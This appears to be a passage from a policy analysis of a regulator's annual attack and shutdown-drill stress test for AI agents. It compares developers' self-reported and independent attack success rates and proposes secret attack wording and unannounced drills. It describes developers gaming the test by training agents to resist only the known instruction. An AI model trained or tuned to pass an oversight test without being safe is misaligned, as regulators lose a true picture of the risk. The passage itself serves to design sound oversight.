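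Birch's loss is small, but its own test found only one successful attack for every six in the independent test. With 1,000 trials in each test, luck cannot explain the gap. The independent team may have tried harder, so the regulator should use the higher figure for now and check whether Birch's results are also low in other tests. Elm passes only because few critical organisations use its model. If 300 such organisations used it, Elm's loss would be $12.6 billion, and since Elm cannot recall the model, the regulator would have to act before the next release.

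A developer could prepare for the test by training its agent to ignore one particular instruction. The regulator would therefore announce the general type of attack but keep the wording secret, and change the target each year. It could check how many critical organisations use an agent by asking hospitals and utilities which agents they use. It could also hold some of the shutdown drills without warning.

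Four passes would not show that the industry was safe, because the test covers only one kind of attack and does not estimate its probability. To look for other dangers, the regulator could run a second exercise each year with a more unusual scenario and no penalty, as the Federal Reserve did for banks in 2024. Developers would have less reason to hide what they found, and the regulator could use the most serious unexpected finding in the following year's binding test.
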